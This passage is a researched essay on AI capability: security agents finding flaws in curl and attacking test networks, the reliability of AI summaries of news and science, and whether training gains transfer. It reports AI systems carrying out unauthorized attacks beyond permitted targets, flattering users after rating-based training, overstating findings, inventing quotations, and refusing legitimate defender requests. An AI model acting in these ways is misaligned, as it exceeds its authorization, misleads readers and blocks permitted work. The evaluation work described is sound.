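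A search that finds nothing proves much less than one that finds a flaw. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. On August 24, 2026, he posted that neither Anthropic's Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more in curl. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that within days, the security company AISLE had found six vulnerabilities there with its own AI system. The account comes from AISLE, but Stenberg's post was public before the company reported its findings. Agents' occasional successes help attackers more directly than owners, because an attacker needs only one flaw, while an owner who wants to be safe has to find them all.

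### From single puzzles to whole networks

In November 2024, Google reported that its agent Big Sleep had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. In August 2025, systems competing in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military's research agency DARPA, found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) that the organisers had planted in real software, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

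The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has tracked the same rise. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in 2023 could do security tasks at the level of an apprentice with under a year's experience, and in 2025 they began completing tasks that typically need ten or more years of experience.

Those tasks test skills separately, but breaking into a network requires combining dozens of steps. AISI therefore built a small, weakly defended company network called The Last Ones, with 32 steps that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete all 32. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder reported that a later version of Mythos Preview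 succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who pointed out that another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks.

AISI then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The network had stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had taken control of the network without human help in every completed run.

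| Model | Test network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

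A 30% success rate is enough for someone who can keep trying, since ten independent attempts would include at least one success 97% of the time. In the December results, the models succeeded on every attempt, which is what pass^k measures. But a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. All twelve successes were on the same network, so they show that GPT-6.2 Astra is consistent there but don't show that it would get into every network of similar difficulty.

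AISI's conditions also favoured the models. It switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. Automated protection software was running, but there was no human or AI security team to respond. A mistake in the set-up let the models reach protected internal systems without first getting through the outer ones. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further limits. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections, the security updates predated September 2026, and the models had a single narrow goal. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems. Not all of these differences made the test easier, because unmaintained old systems often give attackers a way in. AISI also thinks a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

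The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on a wider range of targets, including real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% to 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite". GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so a difficulty rating is a poor guide to what an agent can do. An owner can expect such an agent to find serious flaws in many systems, but can't tell beforehand which flaws it will miss.

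Ordinary customers may not get these results. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that AI models were refusing many requests from professional network defenders. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version for defenders it has vetted.

### What one discovery cost: HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a faster way to work out the secret key in HAWK, which was a candidate for a US digital signature standard. The sender of a message signs it with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who sent it. The designers built HAWK to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

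The attack cut the estimated work of breaking HAWK-512 from 2^150 steps to 2^108, a factor of about four trillion, and that of breaking the larger HAWK-1024 from 2^288 to 2^182, according to *Beyond LWE* (2026). HAWK-512 is still out of practical reach, because a computer that did a trillion steps a second would need about ten trillion years to break it. The researchers demonstrated the method on the smaller HAWK-256, recovering a key within hours on a single server. Anthropic published the result on July 28, 2026, and HAWK left the standards process the next day, according to *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026).

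The Hacker News (2026) reported that several agents worked on the attack for about 60 hours. A researcher with no special expertise in this branch of cryptography occasionally advised them on managing the project. Anthropic said that one researcher worked with Claude over the course of a week and that using the model cost roughly $100,000, which comes to about $1,700 an hour.

That researcher didn't have to supply the specialist mathematics, but the models needed people to set the goal and sometimes to insist on it. Willison (2026) quotes prompts from Anthropic's parallel work on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. In one, the writer complains that the models tend to assume the problem is impossible and so don't try. In others, the model is told to aim for something worth publishing and not to change the target. A model that gives up too early can leave an ability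 unused, and automatic checks on its answers won't reveal this.

The $100,000 is also the cost of a successful search. If only one such search in five finds anything, each discovery costs $500,000 on average. That might still be cheap for testing a scheme that could protect a country's communications, but not for testing a small company's website.

### Reports that nobody had checked

In July 2026, curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month so they could rest. The news report *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026) traces their overload to 2025, when they began to receive many AI-written reports that looked like detailed research but described no real vulnerability. The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% to less than 5%.

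Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, debunked one of these reports. The report placed the flaw in a function that didn't exist, described a crash that didn't happen, and included an invented record of a debugging session. A demonstration would have exposed all this, but the sender had left that to the maintainers. Curl had been paying for confirmed vulnerabilities, which gave people a reason to send in anything plausible. It ended the payments on February 1, 2026.

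Report quality improved within months. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that false reports had stopped being a problem and that the confirmed share was back at 15% to 16%. Maintainers of Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and many other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend. In October, Stenberg added in *ignore the slop* (2026) that AI-assisted reports now often include a good demonstration of the problem. Producing one used to be complicated and now takes "just a prompt or two".

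But the number of reports rose too. In May, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. In *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, Stenberg described several days with about ten new reports each. Assessing a report takes from hours to days, and the better ones take longer. At three hours each, ten reports a day would keep about four people busy full time. Better agents therefore relieved the maintainers of false reports without reducing their workload.

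### Judging how much a flaw matters

Security-testing agents are much better at proving that a program misbehaves than at judging whether the misbehavior puts anyone in danger. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg recounts that a Mythos scan of curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after several hours of work, curl's security team agreed with only one.

A larger batch arrived on November 5 from OSS-Scanner, a free Anthropic service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports what the maintainers made of its 45 claimed vulnerabilities:

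| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), but only five (11%) were vulnerabilities, and the maintainers lowered one of those from medium to low severity. Part of the gap between real problems and vulnerabilities comes from curl's decision to set a higher bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Even so, 80% of the findings were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of reports from all sources earlier in the year. The finding that was completely wrong had the issue backwards, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it was meant to prevent.

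In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg explains why the line is hard to draw. AI tools try strange combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens, but often no real application would ever use that combination. To recognise this, a reviewer has to know how people use curl, which the code doesn't show. Human reporters also misjudge severity, but the problem still limits how much an agent can take over, because the maintainers have to look into all 45 findings to learn which five matter.

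### Repairing flaws safely

Agents have also repaired fewer flaws than they have found. In DARPA's final, the systems repaired 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found, even though they had much less to consider than the maintainers of a program that billions of devices use. A safe repair has to remove the flaw, leave every other feature working and fix any similar mistake nearby.

OSS-Scanner proposed repairs for several of its findings in curl. Some were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study the long report and write the repair. Thirteen days after the reports arrived, 11 of the bugs still needed attention. Stenberg says the repair is usually quick once the team has confirmed a vulnerability, so most of the delay comes from assessment.

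Publishing a repair can create more work, because as soon as curl announces one, researchers use AI to look for gaps in it and for similar mistakes elsewhere. Curl has also received many more AI-assisted code changes, and Stenberg suspects that some of the people submitting them don't understand what their agent wrote. The project now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time. Since October 26, it has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people can help, although this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before the repair is out.

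A repair protects users only once they install it, but installing updates without testing them first is risky. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software installed automatically before customers could test it. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The update was unrelated to flaws found by AI, but the more flaws agents find, the more updates organisations have to install and the less time they have to test each one.

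### Running a security team

A security team also has to decide which systems to protect first, recognise an attack among thousands of harmless alerts, and judge whether to shut down a service that customers need. No quick test shows whether these decisions were right. A team that shuts down a payment system because of a suspicious alert may never find out whether it stopped an attack or only lost a day's sales. Zero Energy had no defenders, so the models' success there is no evidence that they can do this work. *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that the UK government has begun trying advanced models in its own cyber defence.

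A security tester must also attack only the systems it has permission to test. If a company hires it to examine one system, it must leave suppliers' systems alone, even when they offer an easier way in. In September 2026, AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An agent that is better at getting into systems can do more harm when it ignores such limits, and the usual measure of success, whether it got in, doesn't account for this.

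Owners can reduce this risk by having the agent search for flaws in an isolated copy of their system and demonstrate each one there, where failed attempts do little harm. People still have to decide which flaws are urgent and when to change the live system.

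## How far AI summaries can be relied on

Summarising is a much narrower job than running a security team. The instruction is short, the source is usually available, and the result takes a minute to read. Many people already use AI for it. One in five Britons get news through AI, according to a survey by the regulator Ofcom (Ponsford, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, 2026).

No program can fully check a summary, because one document can have many good summaries, and which details matter depends on why someone is reading. A bug fix is easier to check because it either passes its test or fails.

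### Four kinds of error

Take this invented passage:

> In a trial at two hospitals, 120 adults with mild asthma used a new inhaler for eight weeks. They had 30% fewer attacks than patients on the old inhaler. Three stopped using it because of heart palpitations. A doctor who took no part in the trial called the result promising.

| Error | A summary that contains it |
|---|---|
| Invented content | "Patients on the new inhaler also slept better." |
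| Omission | "Over eight weeks, adults with mild asthma had 30% fewer attacks on a new inhaler than on the old one." |
| Overstatement | "The new inhaler cuts asthma attacks by 30%." |
| Wrong attribution | "The researchers called their result promising." |

The sentence with the omission is true, but it leaves out the palpitations, which a reader with a heart condition needed to know about. The overstated sentence gives the right figure but doesn't mention that it is for adults with mild asthma over eight weeks, so the parent of a child with severe asthma might think it applies to their child.

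### How researchers measure faithfulness

Researchers call a summary faithful if the source supports everything in it, so a faithful summary can still leave out an important symptom, such as palpitations.

The most direct test is to have people read the source and rate the summary. This is slow, and people who give one overall rating may reward smooth writing over content. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) therefore asked for separate ratings of informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness.

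Another approach splits the summary into single claims and looks for each one in the source. It can't detect omissions, because a missing fact leaves no claim to look up. It also penalises useful background. If a summary of the inhaler trial explained that asthma narrows the airways, this test would count the explanation as invented. Liu and colleagues argue that such tests are unfair to human writers, because people more often add true context on purpose and models more often make things up. On science articles rewritten for the public, human summaries scored below the models' average when the researchers checked them only against the source. Their scores recovered when the researchers also checked them against outside knowledge.

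A second model can judge summaries far more cheaply, but models tend to favour writing like their own. Liu and colleagues therefore ignored each model's verdicts on its own summaries. False alarms are harder to remove. Suppose 5 summaries in 100 contain something invented, and an automatic judge flags 4 of them along with 10% of the other 95. The measured error rate will be about 13.5% instead of 5%, and most of the flagged summaries will be fine.

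Measured reliability also depends on whether one counts single statements or whole summaries. For *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of summaries of scientific papers, two specialists checked 223 AI-written statements of what 50 papers had contributed. They rated 91.7% as fully supported, none as unsupported, and the rest as partly supported. That is a good result for single statements, but the papers averaged between four and five statements each. If the partly supported ones were spread at random, about a third of the papers would have at least one.

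### Summaries of a supplied document

Liu and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison of AI summaries with human ones. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models five kinds of material to summarize, including very long documents and European legal texts in 24 languages. Three annotators ranked each set of summaries without knowing which one a person had written.

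The annotators ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. On a five-point scale, the human summaries led by 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 led by 0.13 to 0.25 on coherence. So the models wrote more smoothly but conveyed less and made more mistakes, particularly in claims that required reasoning beyond the text. A reader who sees only the summary will not notice these mistakes.

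The human texts were reference summaries, which probably set a higher standard than the notes a busy colleague would write. Some of them may also have been in the models' training data. When the researchers used newly written summaries, the human lead grew. The test predates GPT-6 and the Claude Fable models, which may have narrowed that lead.

Vectara, which sells tools for detecting invented content, or hallucinations, runs a public leaderboard of how often AI models hallucinate in summaries. It asks each model to summarize more than 7,700 texts, using only the text provided. An automatic detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. When Vectara introduced its current set of texts, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. The new and much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and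 Grok-4 were all above 10%.

Error rates were higher than on Vectara's previous leaderboard, but the company had deliberately chosen longer and harder texts, so the increase doesn't show that models had got worse. The strongest models did badly, possibly because models built to reason draw more conclusions of their own. Vectara's instructions forbid this, so the detector may count even a correct inference as an error. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

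### Overstated science and medicine

A detector of invented content can easily miss a claim that is only too broad. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for exactly that in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of three things:

- It described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
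- It put a result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

They then compared each summary with the original. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows the share of the models' summaries of those abstracts that contained one after a simple request to summarise.

| Model family | Older versions | Newer versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 34% (GPT-3.5 Turbo), 50% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 65% (GPT-4o), 41% (GPT-4.5) |
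| Llama | 51% (Llama 2) | 89% (Llama 3.3) |
| Claude | 19% (Claude 2) | 31% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 40% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |

Except for GPT-4.5, each newer version overstated more than the ones before it. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training on people's preferences is partly responsible, because raters may favour confident, widely applicable answers. The difference between Claude's summaries and the originals wasn't statistically significant, although it came close for 3.7 Sonnet.

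Asking for accuracy generally made overstatement more common. When the instructions included "do not introduce any inaccuracies", the share of summaries that overstated findings rose from 65% to 80% for GPT-4o and from 46% to 87% for DeepSeek, though it fell from 31% to 24% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, reduced overstatement, but ordinary chatbot users often can't change it.

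The researchers also compared AI summaries of 100 full medical articles with experts' summaries of the same articles, written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts overstated no more than the articles did, but the odds that a model's summary drew a broad conclusion were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's. This is a ratio of odds rather than percentages, so if 20% of the experts' summaries drew a broad conclusion, about 55% of the models' would. The comparison left out Claude, which had done best on the abstracts.

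In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch calls the definition of overgeneralization "very specific" and advises some skepticism about the conclusions. Some of the changes that meet the definition are mild. One abstract reported that coffee did not lead to more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and a model put this in the present tense, writing that coffee does not increase them. Other changes could mislead a doctor. A trial found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. Both changes count equally, so the total measures how often models broaden a claim, not how often they do harm.

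Overstatement is a separate problem from invention, so comparing models by hallucination rate can miss large differences in how often they overstate findings. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), which used a judging model given human-annotated examples, reports nearly equal hallucination rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (16.1%), GPT-4o (15.9%) and Llama 3.3 (16.4%). On the medical abstracts, their shares of broad conclusions were 40%, 65% and 89%, respectively.

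Other medical studies have had mixed results. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites work by Tang and colleagues in which models summarising medical evidence sometimes overstated results or made them ambiguous. Peters and Chin-Yee quote an earlier study of clinical text that rated summaries from specially adapted models, including GPT-4, above human ones for completeness and correctness. Both findings can be right, because a summary can include every important fact and still state the conclusion too broadly. Liu and colleagues also note that medicine has no agreed standard for an acceptable AI summary. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about similar texts.

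All ten models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested are now out of date. The 2026 ratings by Liu and colleagues cover newer models but don't separate overstatement from other failures of faithfulness, so they can't show whether the trend has continued.

### When the AI has to find the source

Someone who asks a chatbot about the news usually supplies no document, so the chatbot has to search the web, choose sources and summarise them. It can go wrong at each stage. For example, it may summarise an out-of-date article accurately and still give a wrong answer.

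The largest test of this kind is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

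"News Integrity in AI Assistants" found at least one significant problem in 45% of the assistants' answers to questions about the news. Sourcing problems, such as links that don't support the claim beside them, were the most common (31% of answers), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with about 34% for the other three assistants.

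The assistants did best on settled facts, such as how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and worst on changing or disputed stories. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. When asked about bird flu, it relied on a 2006 article to report that a vaccine trial was under way. Of the answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had serious errors in the quotations. In an answer about a strike in Birmingham, Perplexity altered one quotation and apparently made up two more.

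The 45% figure warrants some caution because the journalists were judging how other companies' products had handled their own employers' work, and they didn't rate human answers to the same questions for comparison. Asking for one broadcaster's reporting may also have made sourcing harder for the assistants than it would be with an ordinary user's question. The 20% figure for accuracy depends less on that request, and it was similar for all four assistants.

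Results from 2026 are more mixed. In *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, Huo (2026) reports on a test by the US broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard of how chatbots and search engines handled false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots. Chatbots can therefore be better than search engines, at least for falsehoods that others have already exposed. But in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, Jordaan (2026) describes three audits in which chatbots got facts right yet failed on context and judgement, in ways that could lend conspiracy theories some legitimacy.

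### Why people use summaries that contain errors

If each summary saves ten minutes and one in ten contains a mistake that matters, summaries still save time overall as long as the average mistake wastes less than 100 minutes. The Second Thoughts essayist's podcast summaries easily meet this standard, because a bad one means at most a missed episode. Someone who can't read Finnish, or has no time for a 200-page report, has to choose between a flawed summary and nothing.

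To be sure that a summary has left out nothing important, a reader has to go through the source, which uses up the ten minutes saved. Following a link to confirm one crucial sentence is much quicker, but it works only if the link leads to the right text, and sourcing was the assistants' weakest point in the broadcasters' study. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

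An AI summary is not worth relying on when a mistake could do serious harm and the reader never sees the source. Perplexity told the Czech broadcaster that the law prohibits surrogacy in Czechia, but no law there covers it. A couple who believed this might give up on surrogacy and never learn of the error. A programmer may see an agent's bad code crash, but readers of summaries seldom get such feedback, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that the summaries are right. In separate BBC research, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

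Errors in AI summaries also harm people who never chose to use AI. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation had begun during the appeal. The BBC's reviewer called this unfair to the police. News organisations suffer too, since 42% of UK adults said errors in an AI summary would make them trust the original source less.

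### Reliable gains or only wide use

To tell whether summaries are improving, researchers have to repeat the same test, and few have done so. The BBC's part of the broadcasters' study comes closest, comparing 362 answers from December 2024 with 237 from the following May and June. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. Better subscriptions can't explain the improvement, because the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones. Accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance in samples of that size.

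The assistants also declined fewer questions, going from 3% in the first BBC round to 0.5% in the larger study, which fits the tendency of many models to guess when they lack the information. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results.

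Assistants got better at handling news during roughly the same period in which several model families got worse at summarizing scientific claims without overstating them. Developers can reduce one kind of error without affecting another, and a more capable model isn't automatically more faithful to its sources. In the best 2026 comparison, people's summaries were still more faithful than the models'.

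Use of AI summaries has grown despite their errors. In the Reuters Institute's international surveys, the share of people who get news from chatbots rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026. Readers can rely on today's summaries to decide what to read and to get the gist of something unimportant. They still need the source, or someone who has read it, for a legal position, a treatment or a disputed news story. Most of the growth so far has come from people accepting errors that do them little harm, so adoption figures alone can't show that AI has become reliable at a job.

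## Whether gains carry over from checkable tasks to tasks that need judgement

The argument's fourth premise is that progress in narrow, checkable work carries over to broader tasks, including those where only an experienced person can tell good work from bad. Agents have improved most dependably at work that a program can score, such as fixing code so that it passes tests or breaking into a practice network. They still leave much of the work undone when a person has to judge the result, as curl's maintainers do when they decide which bugs are dangerous.

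### Why checkable tasks improve fastest

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts and a score for each. Suppose a model has two approaches to a problem, one that works 60% of the time and one that works 50% of the time. If a program scores every attempt correctly, about 200 attempts with each approach are enough to tell with reasonable confidence which is better. If the scorer is wrong 30% of the time, the approaches appear to work 54% and 50% of the time, and telling them apart takes about 1,250 attempts with each. A computer running tests can complete that many attempts in an afternoon, but nobody can try a business strategy 1,250 times when each trial might take a year.

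Random scoring mistakes cancel out over enough attempts, but a model learns a consistent bias along with the task. When OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training, the model flattered users more, and collecting more ratings would not have fixed this because users liked being flattered.

Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, stated this idea as a rule called the verifier's law. *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, an article from the venture capital firm Wing, paraphrases the rule as saying that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, in rough proportion. Wei's 2025 essay listed five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good answer is, checking is fast, many answers can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. Making a program run faster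 has all five, since a timer shows how good each version is, while planning how to enter a foreign market has hardly any.

Wei's rule applies only to tasks that developers train a model on. Most kinds of work involve tasks they left out, and the rule can't be used to forecast gains on those tasks.

### Three routes to a broader agent

Transfer is only one of three ways in which a new model could get better at both programming and reviewing contracts. Its scores would look the same on a chart whichever of these had happened:

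- True transfer took place, perhaps because programming and contracts both require a model to track definitions and notice exceptions.
- The developer trained the model on contracts separately. It might have built a practice environment, such as an imitation law office with files and email, and written a rubric for each task. A rubric is a list of requirements, for example that the answer names the clause on ending the contract early, and another model checks the work against it.
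- The developer started from a larger base model. A base model comes out of the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. A larger one usually knows more about everything people have written about, including contracts and code.

The routes lead to different forecasts for a field nobody has trained agents on, such as mediating disputes between neighbours. If true transfer is strong, agents will become better mediators as developers train them on code, to the extent that the two jobs share skills. If breadth comes from separate training, agents will stay about as good at mediation as they are now until someone builds practice disputes and a way to score agents on them. If breadth comes from larger base models, agents will improve with each new generation, but mainly in the parts of mediation that people have written down.

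Finished products combine all three routes, so to isolate transfer, researchers have to train one base model on a single field and test it on others.

### Experiments that train on one field

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available models tuned for reasoning on mathematics, science questions, coding, planning and simple instruction-following. For most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other fields.

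Those models differed in many ways, so the researchers then trained copies of a single model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating worked answers, and others by reinforcement learning. Those trained by reinforcement learning also did well in other fields. The copies that imitated answers often lost some of their general ability, and their internal workings changed much more. Poor transfer can therefore come from the training method and not only from the subject. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve agents, so this result favours the fourth premise.

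Another 2025 study, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* by Cheng, Hao and colleagues, introduced Guru, a collection of about 92,000 training problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and reading tables. Models readily improved at mathematics, code and science when they trained on other fields, but to improve much at logic, simulation or reading tables, they had to train on those fields directly. The researchers linked this to the base model's earlier training, which had included plenty of mathematics, code and science but little of the other three. On this account, reinforcement learning in one field helps a model use what it already knows about another, so it helps much less when the model knows little about that other field.

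If so, gains would probably carry over better to law, which has produced vast amounts of text, than to mediation, where much of the skill lies in noticing how people react. But neither study tested anything like mediation. Every field in Guru has answers that a program can check, so the Guru study measured transfer only between checkable fields. Both studies also used models far smaller than those in today's leading agents.

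More recent work has trained models on judgement directly. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports evidence that simple fine-tuning can bring out a model's ability to evaluate arguments in subjects such as philosophy, where no one can look up the right answer. This suggests that base models already have some of this ability. The result supports training judgement separately, but it doesn't show whether training on code would have had the same effect.

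### What correlations between fields can show

Researchers without access to companies' training methods can still check whether models' scores on different benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses a single scale, which makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch looked for a few underlying factors that could explain models' benchmark scores, much as psychologists do with intelligence tests. One general factor explained much of the variation. Another distinguished models that were good at agent tasks but weaker at mathematics and at interpreting images. Epoch named it "Claudiness", after the models that showed it most.

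True transfer would produce a general factor like this, but so would the other two routes. Pupils at a well-funded school may do better in both French and physics without either subject helping the other. Claudiness suggests that developers' choices matter, since Anthropic has concentrated on coding and agents. If every skill rose automatically with every other, models of similar overall ability would have more similar skill profiles.

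METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared the speed of progress across domains. METR estimated how long the tasks in nine existing benchmarks take people, then calculated time horizons with almost the same formula it uses for software. For some benchmarks it had only each model's overall score, so it assumed that success fell with task length at the same rate as on its software tasks.

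| Field | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | about 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | measured by a different method | about 20 months |

None of the fields showed clear signs of levelling off. Operating a computer was far behind mathematics but improving about as fast, and METR described the gap as a lag of roughly two years. If one field's horizon is r times shorter than another's and doubles every d months, it will take d × log₂(r) months to reach the other's present level. For a 50-fold gap and a four-month doubling time, that is about 23 months. With the 20-month doubling time of self-driving, it would be more than nine years, and the other field would have moved much further ahead by then.

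Similar growth rates don't show that gains on one kind of task carry over to another, because AI companies wanted their models to operate computers and could train them for it. Part of the gap may also have had little to do with reasoning. On one computer-use benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined. Tesla's system is a separate product with its own training, so its slow progress is weak evidence of whether a language model trained on code would get better at driving.

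The choice of fields also limits the comparison. METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, whose main skills hardly appear in these benchmarks. The length of a task doesn't always show how hard it is for a model, either. Models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones, and the price of a freelance programming job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Human time could be just as poor a guide for work that depends on judgement, because how long a researcher spends choosing a question may have little to do with whether it is the right one.

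### METR's judgement tasks

In Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update, METR tested judgement more directly, on work that would matter for automating AI research. One task was to design a new test of what AI systems can do, which METR could use in its own research. The designer has to pick an ability worth measuring, find a task that requires it and foresee how a model might score well without having it. METR's researchers scored the designs.

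METR considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Even so, the ratings had improved. Faisal reports that every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but Claude Opus 5.5 was now "borderline above the bar". A model can evidently reach this bar without producing an evaluation that METR would use.

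A yes-or-no verdict on usefulness can hide gradual progress. In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, 12 models released over three years attempted the same task, reproducing a piece of research. The ability seemed to appear suddenly, but finer measurements showed a trend that someone could have spotted years earlier. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade, so the task would have looked uncheckable. But this is a single task, and it has a known result to work towards, unlike designing an evaluation.

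In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had completed. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. A program can't easily penalise such choices during training, because the agent may do everything else correctly in pursuit of the wrong measure.

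The models also fell short of people on METR's other judgement task, which was to score philosophical arguments. METR has few tasks of this kind, and Faisal notes that this makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

### How to score a philosophical argument

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a benchmark from the non-profit Redwood Research, partly avoids this difficulty. People who may never agree on whether a philosophical position is right can more easily agree that a particular argument against it is weak. METR (2026) used LMCA as one of five tasks in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5.

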